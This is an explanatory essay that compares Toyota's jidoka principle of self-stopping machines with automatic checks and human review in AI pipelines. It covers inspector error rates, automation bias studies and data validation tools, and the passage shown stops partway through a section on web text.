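# Jidoka and automatic error detection in AI pipelines: can built-in checks replace human inspection of outputs?

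## What jidoka is and what it asks of an AI pipeline

Jidoka is Toyota's principle that a machine should detect a fault, stop itself and call a person. Workers also stop the work when they notice a fault. Toyota counts jidoka as one of the two pillars of its production system, along with just-in-time, which means making only what the next step needs, when it needs it. The company loosely translates jidoka as "automation with a human touch". The Japanese term is a play on the ordinary word for automation, with an element meaning "person" added to one character.

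Jidoka is older than Toyota and applies well beyond factories. Organisations that run AI systems often pay people to inspect the outputs, and eventually have to decide whether automatic checks can take over. Jidoka is relevant to that decision because it began with a machine whose built-in check replaced a person who stood and watched. The mechanism was simple enough that we can see why the replacement worked and where it would have failed.

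### A loom that stopped itself

Woven cloth has two sets of threads. The warp runs lengthwise under tension, and a shuttle carries the weft back and forth across it. On an early power loom, either thread could break, and the weft ran out whenever the spool in the shuttle emptied, but the loom kept running. Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka* describes how the loom then fed warp into the fabric with no weft across it, or kept weaving with a broken warp thread missing. The longer it ran like this, the more cloth it spoiled, so somebody had to watch it.

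Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor whose loom business preceded Toyota Motor, built a power loom that stopped when the weft broke or ran out. Toyota says the loom was completed in 1897, but its general account of the production system dates the stopping device to 1896. The model Toyoda's firm released in 1905 also stopped when a warp thread broke, and it kept the warp at a constant tension so that threads broke less often.

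AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)* shows how detection worked on the most famous of these machines, the Type G of 1924. A small strip of sheet metal hung from every warp thread, held up by the thread's tension. When a thread broke, its strip dropped and blocked a bar that slid back and forth underneath, which tripped another mechanism that switched the loom off. For the weft, a three-pronged fork pressed the yarn against a metal grill. If the yarn was missing, nothing held the fork back, so it slipped through the grill and that movement stopped the loom.

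Both devices respond to the pull of a thread and don't examine the cloth itself. Measuring that pull is an excellent way to detect one kind of spoiled cloth, but it misses others. For example, stained yarn pulls as hard as clean yarn, so the loom would have woven it in without stopping.

The Type G also replaced empty shuttles without calling a worker. A pin pressed a piece of wood towards a slot in the spool, and the yarn wound on the spool kept the wood out. Once the yarn had run down, the wood entered the slot, and the loom ejected the old shuttle and pushed in a full one. It did this without slowing down, according to *Mechanical Engineering Heritage No.16*, an entry in the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers' list of historic machines. A machine can handle an empty shuttle because the remedy is always the same, whereas a snapped thread needs a person to find the ends and tie them.

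Weaving sheds needed fewer people as a result. In the late 1920s and early 1930s, one weaver was in charge of 30 to 50 Type G looms, according to *Group Running of Looms* by the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology. The figure is Toyota's own, and the automatic shuttle change contributed as well as the automatic stops. Still, nobody can watch 50 looms at once, so the weaver must have relied on the machines to stop themselves.

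### Detect, stop, fix, remove the cause

Most modern accounts break jidoka into four steps, and the division goes back to an article by the author of The Lean Thinker's *Respect, Standards and Jidoka* (2021):

1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Stop the work.
3. Put the immediate fault right.
4. Trace what caused it and change the process so that it does not come back.

When a thread snaps on the loom, the strip falls, the drive stops, and the weaver ties the thread. The fourth step, asking why threads keep snapping, takes place away from the machine and might lead to a device that holds the warp at constant tension. The Lean Thinker gives the example of an air wrench left in the wrong work area. The immediate fix is to put it back. But the wrench was there because a worker's own had broken and borrowing a neighbour's was easier than reporting it, so the countermeasure is to repair the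 broken wrench and give workers a better way to report breakages.

A stop helps only if somebody knows about it. The signal that shows where work has stopped or needs help is called an andon. Some Type G looms had a mechanical one, a metal indicator that could show white or red. In *TPS and Jidoka*, Smalley interviewed Tomo Harada, who spent 35 years at Toyota and helped start its first automated engine plant, about how the later versions arose. Once machines in the engine shops began stopping by themselves, supervisors needed to find the stopped one quickly. The shops first put a lamp on each machine and later hung large lit boards overhead that showed stops on any of them.

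Where fitting a sensor was impractical, engineers gave the worker a cord to pull. Toyota UK, in *Jidoka*, calls a stop triggered by the machine mechanical jidoka and one triggered by a worker human jidoka. An assembly line can stop after a short delay, which gives a team leader a chance to fix the problem first.

Harada separates two aims that people often conflate. The first is to free people from watching machines. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who laid the foundations of the production system, came to the car company from the loom works after the Second World War and found one man standing at each machine tool. He thought this odd and had operators walk between two machines, then three, then four. The second aim is to build quality in at each process, so that nobody has to rely on inspection further down the line to achieve it.

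A company can achieve one of these without the other. An AI developer that replaces its inspectors with an automatic filter frees people from watching, but if no one asks why the filter keeps catching the same fault, the underlying process does not improve. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (2026), an engineer's account of daily work with AI models, recommends correcting the individual error at once, then naming the class of error broadly enough that a new rule would prevent at least two different future mistakes, and recording the rule with its reason. This routine corresponds to steps three and four, though it is one practitioner's habit and has no measured effect.

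### Shingo's three kinds of inspection

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, classified inspection by what people do with the result. Grout and Downs describe his scheme in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*. Judgment inspection sorts defective products from good ones after the work is done. Informative inspection feeds its findings back to whoever runs the process, so they can correct it. Source inspection checks whether the conditions for good work hold before the work starts.

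In Shingo's best-known example, workers assembled a device with two push buttons and a spring under each, and sometimes forgot a spring. In the improved method, the worker counts two springs into a small dish before assembling the device. A spring left in the dish means that the device lacks one, and the worker can fix it immediately. The check takes only a glance, so every unit gets it. Shingo calls this a self-check, a form of informative inspection, because the worker sees the error right after making it.

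Grout and Downs illustrate source inspection with a case from General Motors. A welding machine attached nuts to a sheet metal panel, but the feed sometimes jammed out of the operator's sight and the machine cycled with no nut in place. The company often found out only when someone tried to bolt a part to the finished car body. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that current flowed only if a nut was there to conduct it, and the machine would not weld without that current.

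Shingo considered source inspection ideal and warned against relying on judgment inspection. This ranking is awkward for AI because a filter that discards bad outputs is judgment inspection, and it is often the easiest check to add. Grout and Downs also acknowledge that mistake-proofing devices work well against omissions and oversights but are less effective than statistical sampling against defects caused by gradual variation in a measurement. The dish, for example, reveals when a spring is missing but not when one is slightly too weak.

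### Doing the work by hand first

Toyota's account of jidoka requires people to be able to do the work smoothly and correctly by hand, and to recognise its abnormalities, before they build detection into a machine. They improve the manual work until anyone can do it, and only then transfer it to the machine, along with the means of detecting what goes wrong. Toyota adds that machines cannot improve on their own and that only humans can improve the work. That claim is company philosophy, but the practical condition doesn't depend on it. An engineer cannot design a detector for a broken thread without knowing that threads break and what breakage does to cloth.

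Ohno advised factories to teach workers when to stop the line before trying to make it stop by itself, according to Miller's summary in *Gemba Keiei Chapter 22*. The Lean Thinker is stricter about what workers must learn. It counts any deviation from the standard as a problem, and holds that a good standard leaves no doubt about whether it has been met.

In an AI pipeline, human inspectors catch faulty outputs and also learn what kinds of fault exist. After months of reading outputs closely, a team can list the ways they go wrong and design checks for them, instead of guessing at the faults on the first day. If the team then stops reading outputs altogether, it loses one of the main ways to find new kinds of fault. That loss is easy to overlook when comparing an inspector's wages with the price of an automated check.

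### The stages of an AI pipeline

An AI model is a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model performs some task well on examples. The pipeline is the series of stages that produce the model and put it to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in practice these stages overlap and that different developers sometimes carry them out. The example here is an invented insurer that builds a model to summarise claim files. Its staff use the summaries to decide what to pay.

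Developers first collect data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a format the model can learn from. Labelling it often takes a good deal of human labour. At the insurer, a check at this stage would test whether every file has a matching summary, whether dates and amounts have the right form, and whether this year's files resemble last year's. In Shingo's scheme this is source inspection, because it comes before the work that depends on the data.

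During training, the computer measures how far the model's answers are from the examples, changes the model's numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this a very large number of times. A check at this stage monitors the run's measurements, especially the error, and raises an alarm if they jump or become nonsensical. It can detect that the computation has gone wrong, but it is little help in judging whether the insurer's summaries will be fair to claimants.

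The next stage is evaluation, which *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) calls testing and validation and defines as the process of determining that a model performs well enough to deploy. The usual method is to run the model on examples kept out of training and compare its score with a threshold. Preferably, this is done for separate groups of cases as well as overall, because a good average can hide a bad result on one group, such as handwritten files.

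At release, the model goes into the larger system where people or software will act on its output. A check then confirms that the correct version is running, that it responds fast enough, and that files reach it in the same form as in training.

The outputs in use come next. An automatic check may apply a fixed rule, such as that every sum in a summary must appear in the file. It may also use a second model, or compare this week's outputs with last month's. If the system is an agent (a model that takes a series of actions with software tools), the check must also cover its actions, because an agent can take unsafe actions and still reach a correct answer.

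*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources on AI systems in live use. Detection and alerting, which match jidoka's steps of detecting a problem and calling for help, mostly run without people. Choosing what to measure is mostly manual, and setting thresholds is often only partly automated. People also still do much of the work of finding out why an alarm went off, which is jidoka's root-cause step.

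The review also gives reasons not to assume that automatic monitoring is effective. Naveed and colleagues divide a live system into five layers, from incoming data to business results, and none of the 94 sources covers monitoring for all five. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate it in live production. Many of those 45 are vendors' web pages, so the count partly reflects how companies write marketing copy, but an insurer shopping for a monitoring tool will read the same pages.

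### Anticipated and unanticipated faults

A fault here is anything wrong in data, a training run or an output that would matter to the people who rely on the result. A fault is anticipated if someone thought of that kind of fault when building the checks and so could design a check to catch it, and unanticipated if no check was designed to catch that kind. For Toyoda's loom, a broken thread was an anticipated fault. Stained yarn was unanticipated, because none of the stopping devices was designed to detect it.

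At the insurer, someone foresees that the model may get amounts wrong and writes a rule that every amount in the summary must appear in the file. Then the model starts attributing one passenger's injuries to another. The amounts are all correct, so the summary passes and the wrong person gets the money. The distinction depends on what the builders foresaw, and it doesn't reliably predict what a check will catch. A check can miss the fault it was built for, and a broad check sometimes catches a fault no one had imagined.

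Ohno described a machine that turns out defects as "running" and reserved "working" for one that stops instead. AI systems are prone to running in this sense. Naveed and colleagues observe that they can stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety declines.

### When self-stopping works

The loom did well because several things were true of broken threads at the same time. Neither Toyota nor Shingo published the following list; it is an inference from the loom. Self-stopping works for a given kind of fault when:

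1. people know what good work is;
2. the fault shows a measurable sign;
3. a sensor picks up the sign in time;
4. stopping costs less than running on;
5. someone responds.

The five conditions apply to each kind of fault separately. A loom with Toyoda's sensors meets all five for a broken thread but fails the second for a stain. Similarly, an AI pipeline can be ready to stop itself over wrong amounts but far from ready to do so over misleading summaries.

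Good work was easy to recognize in weaving, where a thread is either there or not. It is harder to recognize in a summary, because two experienced claims handlers may disagree about whether an omission matters. Until they settle that, there is no specification, or written statement of what a correct item is, to check the summary against.

A modern factory line shows how much automatic checks depend on the signal they measure. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put a robot with learned controllers on an electric-motor line, where it inserted cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance and soldered them. A stuck cable was hard to see in the camera images, but a force sensor under the motor detected it clearly, and the robot then pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again. Over about five hours and 108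 motors, 322 of 324 insertions succeeded. In the two failures, the success detector triggered before the cable was fully seated, and the cable later came loose. The signal it measured usually accompanies a seated cable, but did not in these cases. An operator still returned roughly every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload, and had time to test finished motors electrically.

Harada gives two reasons for detecting a fault quickly. Delay creates waste, and it lets evidence disappear, so even a day-old report often comes too late to show what caused a defect. The insurer may learn of a wrong summary only when a claimant appeals months later, and by then the model, the data and the staff may all have changed.

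Stopping a loom meant a few idle minutes, while letting it run spoiled more and more cloth. In an AI pipeline, halting a large training run is much more disruptive than holding back one summary until somebody has read it. A stop can also cause harm. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, notes that needlessly stopping an escalator can injure the people riding it.

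Perez also describes a case in which nobody responded. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked, working stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Perez then used two language models to code records of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. That share is not a failure rate for stops in general, since a stop that prevents harm may never enter such a record. But it does suggest that once an AI system is causing harm, people often lack either the authority or the technical means to halt it. In day-to-day monitoring, the more common problem is probably an excess of alerts. Naveed and colleagues report that badly set thresholds produce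 so many that engineers grow numb to them.

### A check on 1,000 outputs

An example with invented numbers shows how those alerts pile up even when a check is good. Suppose the insurer's model writes 1,000 summaries and 20 of them are faulty. An automatic check flags 90% of the faulty summaries (its catch rate) and passes the rest as good (misses). It also raises false alarms on 5% of the good summaries.

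| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The check flags 18 of the 20 faulty summaries and 49 of the 980 good ones, so 27% of the flagged summaries are faulty. A person who reads only the flagged summaries reads 67 instead of 1,000. Of the 933 that passed, two are faulty, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% before the check.

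The low share of real alarms comes mainly from the rarity of faults. If *p* is the share of items that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, this gives 0.27. If the model improves until only 2 in 1,000 summaries are faulty, the same check raises about 52 alarms per 1,000 summaries, of which fewer than 2, or 3.5%, are real. Improving the model therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, which is one reason people stop responding to alarms.

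The same figure determines how bad an error must be to justify stopping. At 27%, holding a flagged summary for a person is worthwhile if letting a faulty one through would be more than about 3.7 times as bad as the hold. At 3.5%, it would have to be more than about 29 times as bad.

A check's catch rate also depends on the mix of faults in the outputs. Suppose 18 of the 20 faulty summaries had wrong amounts and the other 2 attributed an injury to the wrong passenger. If the check caught all the wrong amounts but missed both wrong passengers, its catch rate was 90%. If next month's faulty summaries have 2 wrong amounts and 18 wrong passengers, the same check will catch only 2 of 20, a catch rate of 10%.

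Two misses in 1,000 may still be an improvement, because the person who used to read every summary also missed some faults. The check's record is hard to judge until someone has counted how many that person missed.

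## Measuring the human inspection that would be replaced

The most consistent finding in research on inspectors since the early twentieth century is that they make mistakes, according to *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* by See, Drury and colleagues. People can get down to about one error in a thousand on very simple accept-or-reject tasks, but most inspection is more complicated, and error rates of 20% to 30% are typical. Engineers who write inspection procedures still often assume that the inspector will catch everything.

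### The Sandia experiment

Judi See, a human-factors specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, studied inspectors in the US nuclear weapons programme for *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. The 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect, and rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. See puts the industry's average catch rate at 80%, so these inspectors caught slightly more defective parts than average but also rejected far more good parts than inspectors usually do.

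Inexperience and haste are unlikely to explain the errors in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014). See planned to recruit only people who had routinely inspected parts for at least a year, and to train them to 90% accuracy before the test. The parts were small foil tabs from components critical to detonation and safety, and the inspectors spent about a minute on each. In the preliminary results, average accuracy was 85%, but it ranged from roughly 10% for some kinds of defect to 90% for others.

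Applied to the 1,000 summaries with 20 faults from the invented insurer, the Sandia rates compare with the earlier invented check as follows.

| | Faults caught | Faults missed | Good items rejected | Share of rejections that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors at Sandia's rates | 17 | 3 | 343 | 5% |
| Invented automatic check | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |

Claims handlers probably won't match these rates exactly, since reading a summary differs from looking for creases in foil. The Sandia test must also have contained a larger share of faults than the insurer's summaries, because at a 2% fault rate, 140 parts would have included only about three defective ones, too few to test eight kinds of defect.

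Catch rates alone are a poor way to compare inspectors, because anyone can catch every fault by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory deals with this by splitting performance in two. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty items from good ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before calling an item faulty. If *H* is the catch rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then

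sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive criterion means that someone leans towards passing items, and a negative one means that they lean towards rejecting them. Sandia's averages give a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3. If the inspectors had kept that sensitivity but demanded enough evidence to reject only 5% of good parts, their catch rate would have dropped to about 41%. This calculation is rough because it treats 82 people as one, but it shows how much of the 85% depended on a willingness to scrap good parts. The invented check, with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-rejection rate, has a sensitivity of about 2.9.

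See's study also tested having a second inspector re-examine the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. In the final results, this was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy, although it had looked promising partway through the study. A team that plans to send only the "unsure" cases to a second reader should probably check first that its readers tend to be unsure about the cases they get wrong.

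Hiring better inspectors is also difficult, because individuals differ a great deal but nobody has found a reliable way to pick the good ones in advance. See and colleagues describe seven studies of X-ray screening with more than 1,000 airport security officers, in which no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

### Long watches and rare faults

The Sandia inspectors rated inspection as demanding, mainly in mental effort. People find that effort hard to sustain, and See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours of continuous visual inspection. They also warn that automation can make attention slip further if a machine searches for faults and the person only watches the machine, because an active task becomes a passive one. This is a reason for caution about the most common compromise in AI pipelines, where an automatic check inspects the outputs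 and a person monitors the check.

The rarity of faults also matters. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Older experiments on vigilance had suggested the same effect, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that they used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. Wolfe's searchers could look for as long as they liked, as a person reading a summary can.

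People could miss rare targets because they become worse at detecting them or more reluctant to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

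For the insurer, this means that as the model improves, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining faults, though they will let fewer through in total. At Wolfe's rates, they would miss 35 of the 500 faults in one set of 1,000 items and 3 of the 10 faults in another. A catch rate that the insurer measured when the model was bad will therefore overstate the reviewers' performance once the model is good, and so will one from a training exercise in which half the examples are faulty.

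Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people got feedback on their accuracy after every item, presumably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes shift the other way and start to include milder examples as clear ones become rare. Reviewers of summaries often get no feedback and work to a loose standard, so they may well start flagging clumsy wording as a fault when real errors become rare. The pooled studies all tested visual search, so their findings may not apply in exactly the same way to reading text.

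### People who check an AI's work

Someone who reviews an AI's output starts from an answer that already looks finished, whereas a weaver looking for broken threads had no one suggesting that the cloth was fine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic system's suggestions, including wrong ones. Several recent experiments have tried to measure it.

The largest study comes closest to the insurer's situation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them to accept the figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand, copying the kinds of error that language models make on this task. Each participant saw ten tables. The figures for the first three were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether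 first impressions mattered. The other seven counted towards the results, and four of them had wrong figures.

People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck and colleagues report that participants corrected 82% of figures with a slip such as confused digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A simple program could find the errors people caught best by comparing the figure with the table. People missed most of the errors that called for understanding, although catching these is the usual reason for keeping a person.

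Beck and colleagues also varied the task. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one, while the rest only had to flag it. The extra typing led people to flag less, so they missed more wrong figures but also flagged fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The typing therefore mostly affected how readily people flagged figures, not how well they told right from wrong. Flagging less is still a drawback where a miss does more harm than a false alarm, and it can easily be avoided by letting the reviewer flag an output in one click and leaving the correction to a separate step.

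Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference to performance, though the bonus was small, at £0.75. First impressions made no real difference either. The best predictor of performance was attitude to AI and automation, which about 1,200 of the participants had reported in a questionnaire a week earlier. Those who were sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign people to be sceptics, so this does not establish that making reviewers more suspicious would improve their work. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without an AI suggestion, so it measures how well people check an AI but not how much the AI's answer distorted their judgment.

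Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of attributing a mark to an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

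When the given mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. With the AI label, the gap was 0.3 points (22%) larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or considered themselves good with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

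The size of the gap under both labels seems more important than the headline 22%. The wrong mark was 3 points off, and although the teachers had the right answer in front of them, they still finished between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the correct mark on average, whoever had supposedly done the marking. Much of what people call automation bias may be a tendency to move toward any answer that is already on the page. If so, telling reviewers to distrust AI will have a limited effect, and having them form their own view before they see the model's may help more.

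Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18 percentage points after adjustment.

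These averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. But the comparison group had correct advice throughout, which probably helped. A doctor who rejected every planted error would still have lacked that help, so the 14-point gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the lack of good advice.

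The same caution applies to a more dramatic result from Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated X-ray images next to suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. An experiment on hiring offers a cleaner comparison. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people showed little bias when they picked candidates without AI advice, but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. The advice clearly made their choices worse than they would have been without it.

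All of these experiments used simulated work, and the one piece of counter-evidence comes from a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. There was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the study doesn't establish how often they would have caught a wrong assessment, because the researchers did not plant any errors.

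I would not be surprised if a team reviewing AI outputs caught anywhere from 30% to 80% of faults, depending mostly on the kind of fault.

 

### Faults that nobody asked them to find

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what counted as an error. The Sandia inspectors had eight kinds of defect to look for, and the participants in *Bias in the Loop* could only accept a figure or flag it. Nobody earned credit for noticing that a table came from the wrong company or that the question made no sense. The experiments therefore measure how well people do the part of inspection that is easiest to automate.

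Goulas and colleagues invited the teachers to add anything they liked at the end, and some described circumstances that an AI grader would not know about and that were not in the marking scheme, such as a pupil's illness, lessons missed because the teacher was absent, or a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Similarly, a claims handler may notice that three unrelated claimants describe their accidents in the same words, and some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about a version of GPT-4o that did well on other tests.

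These anecdotes don't show how often people notice such things. Tired reviewers who expect no faults and are reading a plausible answer may rarely notice them. An organisation can find out only by keeping a record.

### Testing one's own reviewers

Airports already test their screeners during normal work. Many countries require a system that projects a fictitious weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). A screener who spots the fake item learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain.

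The insurer can do the same with summaries. It takes some that two experienced handlers agree are correct and puts one fault into each, such as a wrong amount, an injury attributed to the wrong passenger, or an omission that changes the meaning. The faults should resemble those in past complaints and corrections. The altered summaries then go into the ordinary queue, where reviewers can't tell them from the others, and the system withdraws them before anyone uses one to pay a claim.

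Measuring false alarms takes more work, because somebody has to decide whether a flagged summary was in fact good. That person should judge a mixture of flagged and unflagged summaries without knowing which were flagged, or the reviewer's verdict will influence theirs. Experts will not always agree, just as maintainers of the same software disagree about which changes to accept, so recording disputed cases separately is better than forcing a verdict.

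The automatic check should process the same items, and neither it nor the reviewers should have access to the other's results. If the insurer plans to keep reviewers and show them the check's flags, it needs to test that arrangement too, because the experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect different results.

The record should list catches by kind of fault, because the mix of planted faults will rarely match the mix of real ones. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 planted wrong amounts and 20 of 50 planted wrong passengers score 65% overall. If 90% of real faults were wrong amounts and 10% were wrong passengers, the same reviewers would catch 85% of them.

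Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 17 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. If they catch 85 of 100, the range narrows to 77% to 91%. Planting many faults at once would produce results sooner, but it would also make faults more common and so change the behaviour that the insurer wants to measure. If 1,000 summaries contain 20 real faults, adding 10 planted ones raises the share of faulty summaries from 2% to about 3%, and collecting 100 results then takes 10,000 summaries.

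Planting faults also improves reviewers' performance, at least on the kinds of fault that are planted. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter among similar ones. They mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, and told the student where it had been. In one of the experiments, the catch rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68% to 76%, with no reliable change in false alarms. But when students were looking for two different letters and the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A programme that plants only wrong amounts may therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong amounts but not other faults. Planting is also not always the best use of money. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it did not improve detection over having two people read each case.

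Drug manufacturers face a decision like the insurer's, but under formal rules. European rules for sterile medicines, quoted in the PDA Letter, require automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection. Manufacturers must also test the equipment with representative defects before they start it and at intervals during each batch. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* adds that passing such a test only describes performance at one moment. The rule is a sensible model, but it only requires testing against defects that someone has already thought of.

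The insurer can also give reviewers a box for anything that seems wrong but fits no category, and have someone read the entries. After a few months, it can count how many new kinds of fault came from the box and how many summaries people had to read to find each new kind.

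## Checking training data before it is used

A reviewer who corrects a faulty summary fixes only that summary. If the fault came from hundreds of wrong training examples, the model will keep repeating it until someone repairs the examples. Checks on training data, the AI counterpart of Shingo's source inspection, are meant to find such examples before training starts.

People can inspect a tiny data set by hand, but real ones are too large and often keep arriving in big chunks, as Mewald and Polyzotis (2018) point out in *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation*, the post that launched Google's data-checking tool. The data is still worth checking because, as Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), errors in it can cancel out the gains from better training methods.

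### Rules for each record

The checks that take the least work are rules that every record has to satisfy. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at Amazon, now known as Deequ, that lets people write "unit tests" for data, like the small tests programmers write for code. The user states what the data should look like, and the software determines what to count.

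Their example is the viewing log of a video service. Every record must have a customer number, no count may be negative, and a viewing must start before it ends. Another rule compares columns by requiring that the postcode and city predict the country of residence with 99% precision. If they don't, one of the three columns probably contains errors. At the insurer, similar rules would require every payment to be positive and every accident to come before its claim.

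A failed Deequ check produces either a warning or an error. In the video example, a batch of unusual size triggers a warning at three standard deviations from the average of earlier batches and an error at four. If batch sizes followed a bell curve, chance alone would cause a warning about once in 370 batches and an error about once in 16,000. With daily batches, that is about one false warning a year and one false error in over 40 years. Real batch sizes don't follow a bell curve so closely, but having two thresholds still lets a person review doubtful batches while the software blocks only extreme ones.

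Google's tool compares the data with a schema, a description of what each field may contain. The documentation for TensorFlow, the software family the tool belongs to, lists the anticipated faults the tool can detect and the exact condition for each, such as a true-or-false field that contains a number above 1. The approach has lasted. Amazon's cloud business has offered a data-quality service built on Deequ since 2023, according to AWS's *Test data quality at scale with Deequ*.

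Schelter and colleagues also give an example of an error that such rules miss. A catalogue lists a red product as blue, and the record passes because blue is a permitted colour. At the insurer, a payment recorded as £4,300 instead of £3,400 would pass in the same way. A person who looked only at the table would miss it too. To find the error, a person or program has to check the record against the original file.

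### Shifts in the data as a whole

Every record can satisfy the rules while the collection has changed. A simple way to measure this for categories is to take the largest change in any category's share, which mathematicians call the L-infinity distance. If *p* is a category's share in the old data and *q* its share in the new, then

distance = the largest value of |*p* − *q*| over all categories.

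Suppose the insurer compares this year's claims with last year's.

| Type of claim | Last year | This year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Home | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| Travel | 10% | 17% | 7 points |

The distance is 0.08. Whether that should raise an alarm depends on the number of files. If nothing had changed, the motor share in a random batch of 1,000 files would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so an 8-point drop would be very unlikely to occur by chance. In a batch of 100 files, the standard deviation would be about 5 points, and the same drop would be unremarkable.

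The measure can miss large changes in small categories. If the share of handwritten files tripled from 1% to 3%, the distance would be only 0.02, which is below most thresholds. Missing this change matters if the model is bad at handwriting. The measure also covers only the columns that someone chose to compare.

A shift isn't necessarily a fault, either. More travel claims could mean a data feed broke or the insurer started selling more travel policies. The software can't tell these apart, but someone who knows the business often can in a minute. The same comparison is useful after release, with the files the model receives as the new data.

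### Duplicates and junk in web text

Language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. Free text has no columns to write rules for, so developers remove duplicates and then try to separate good documents from junk.

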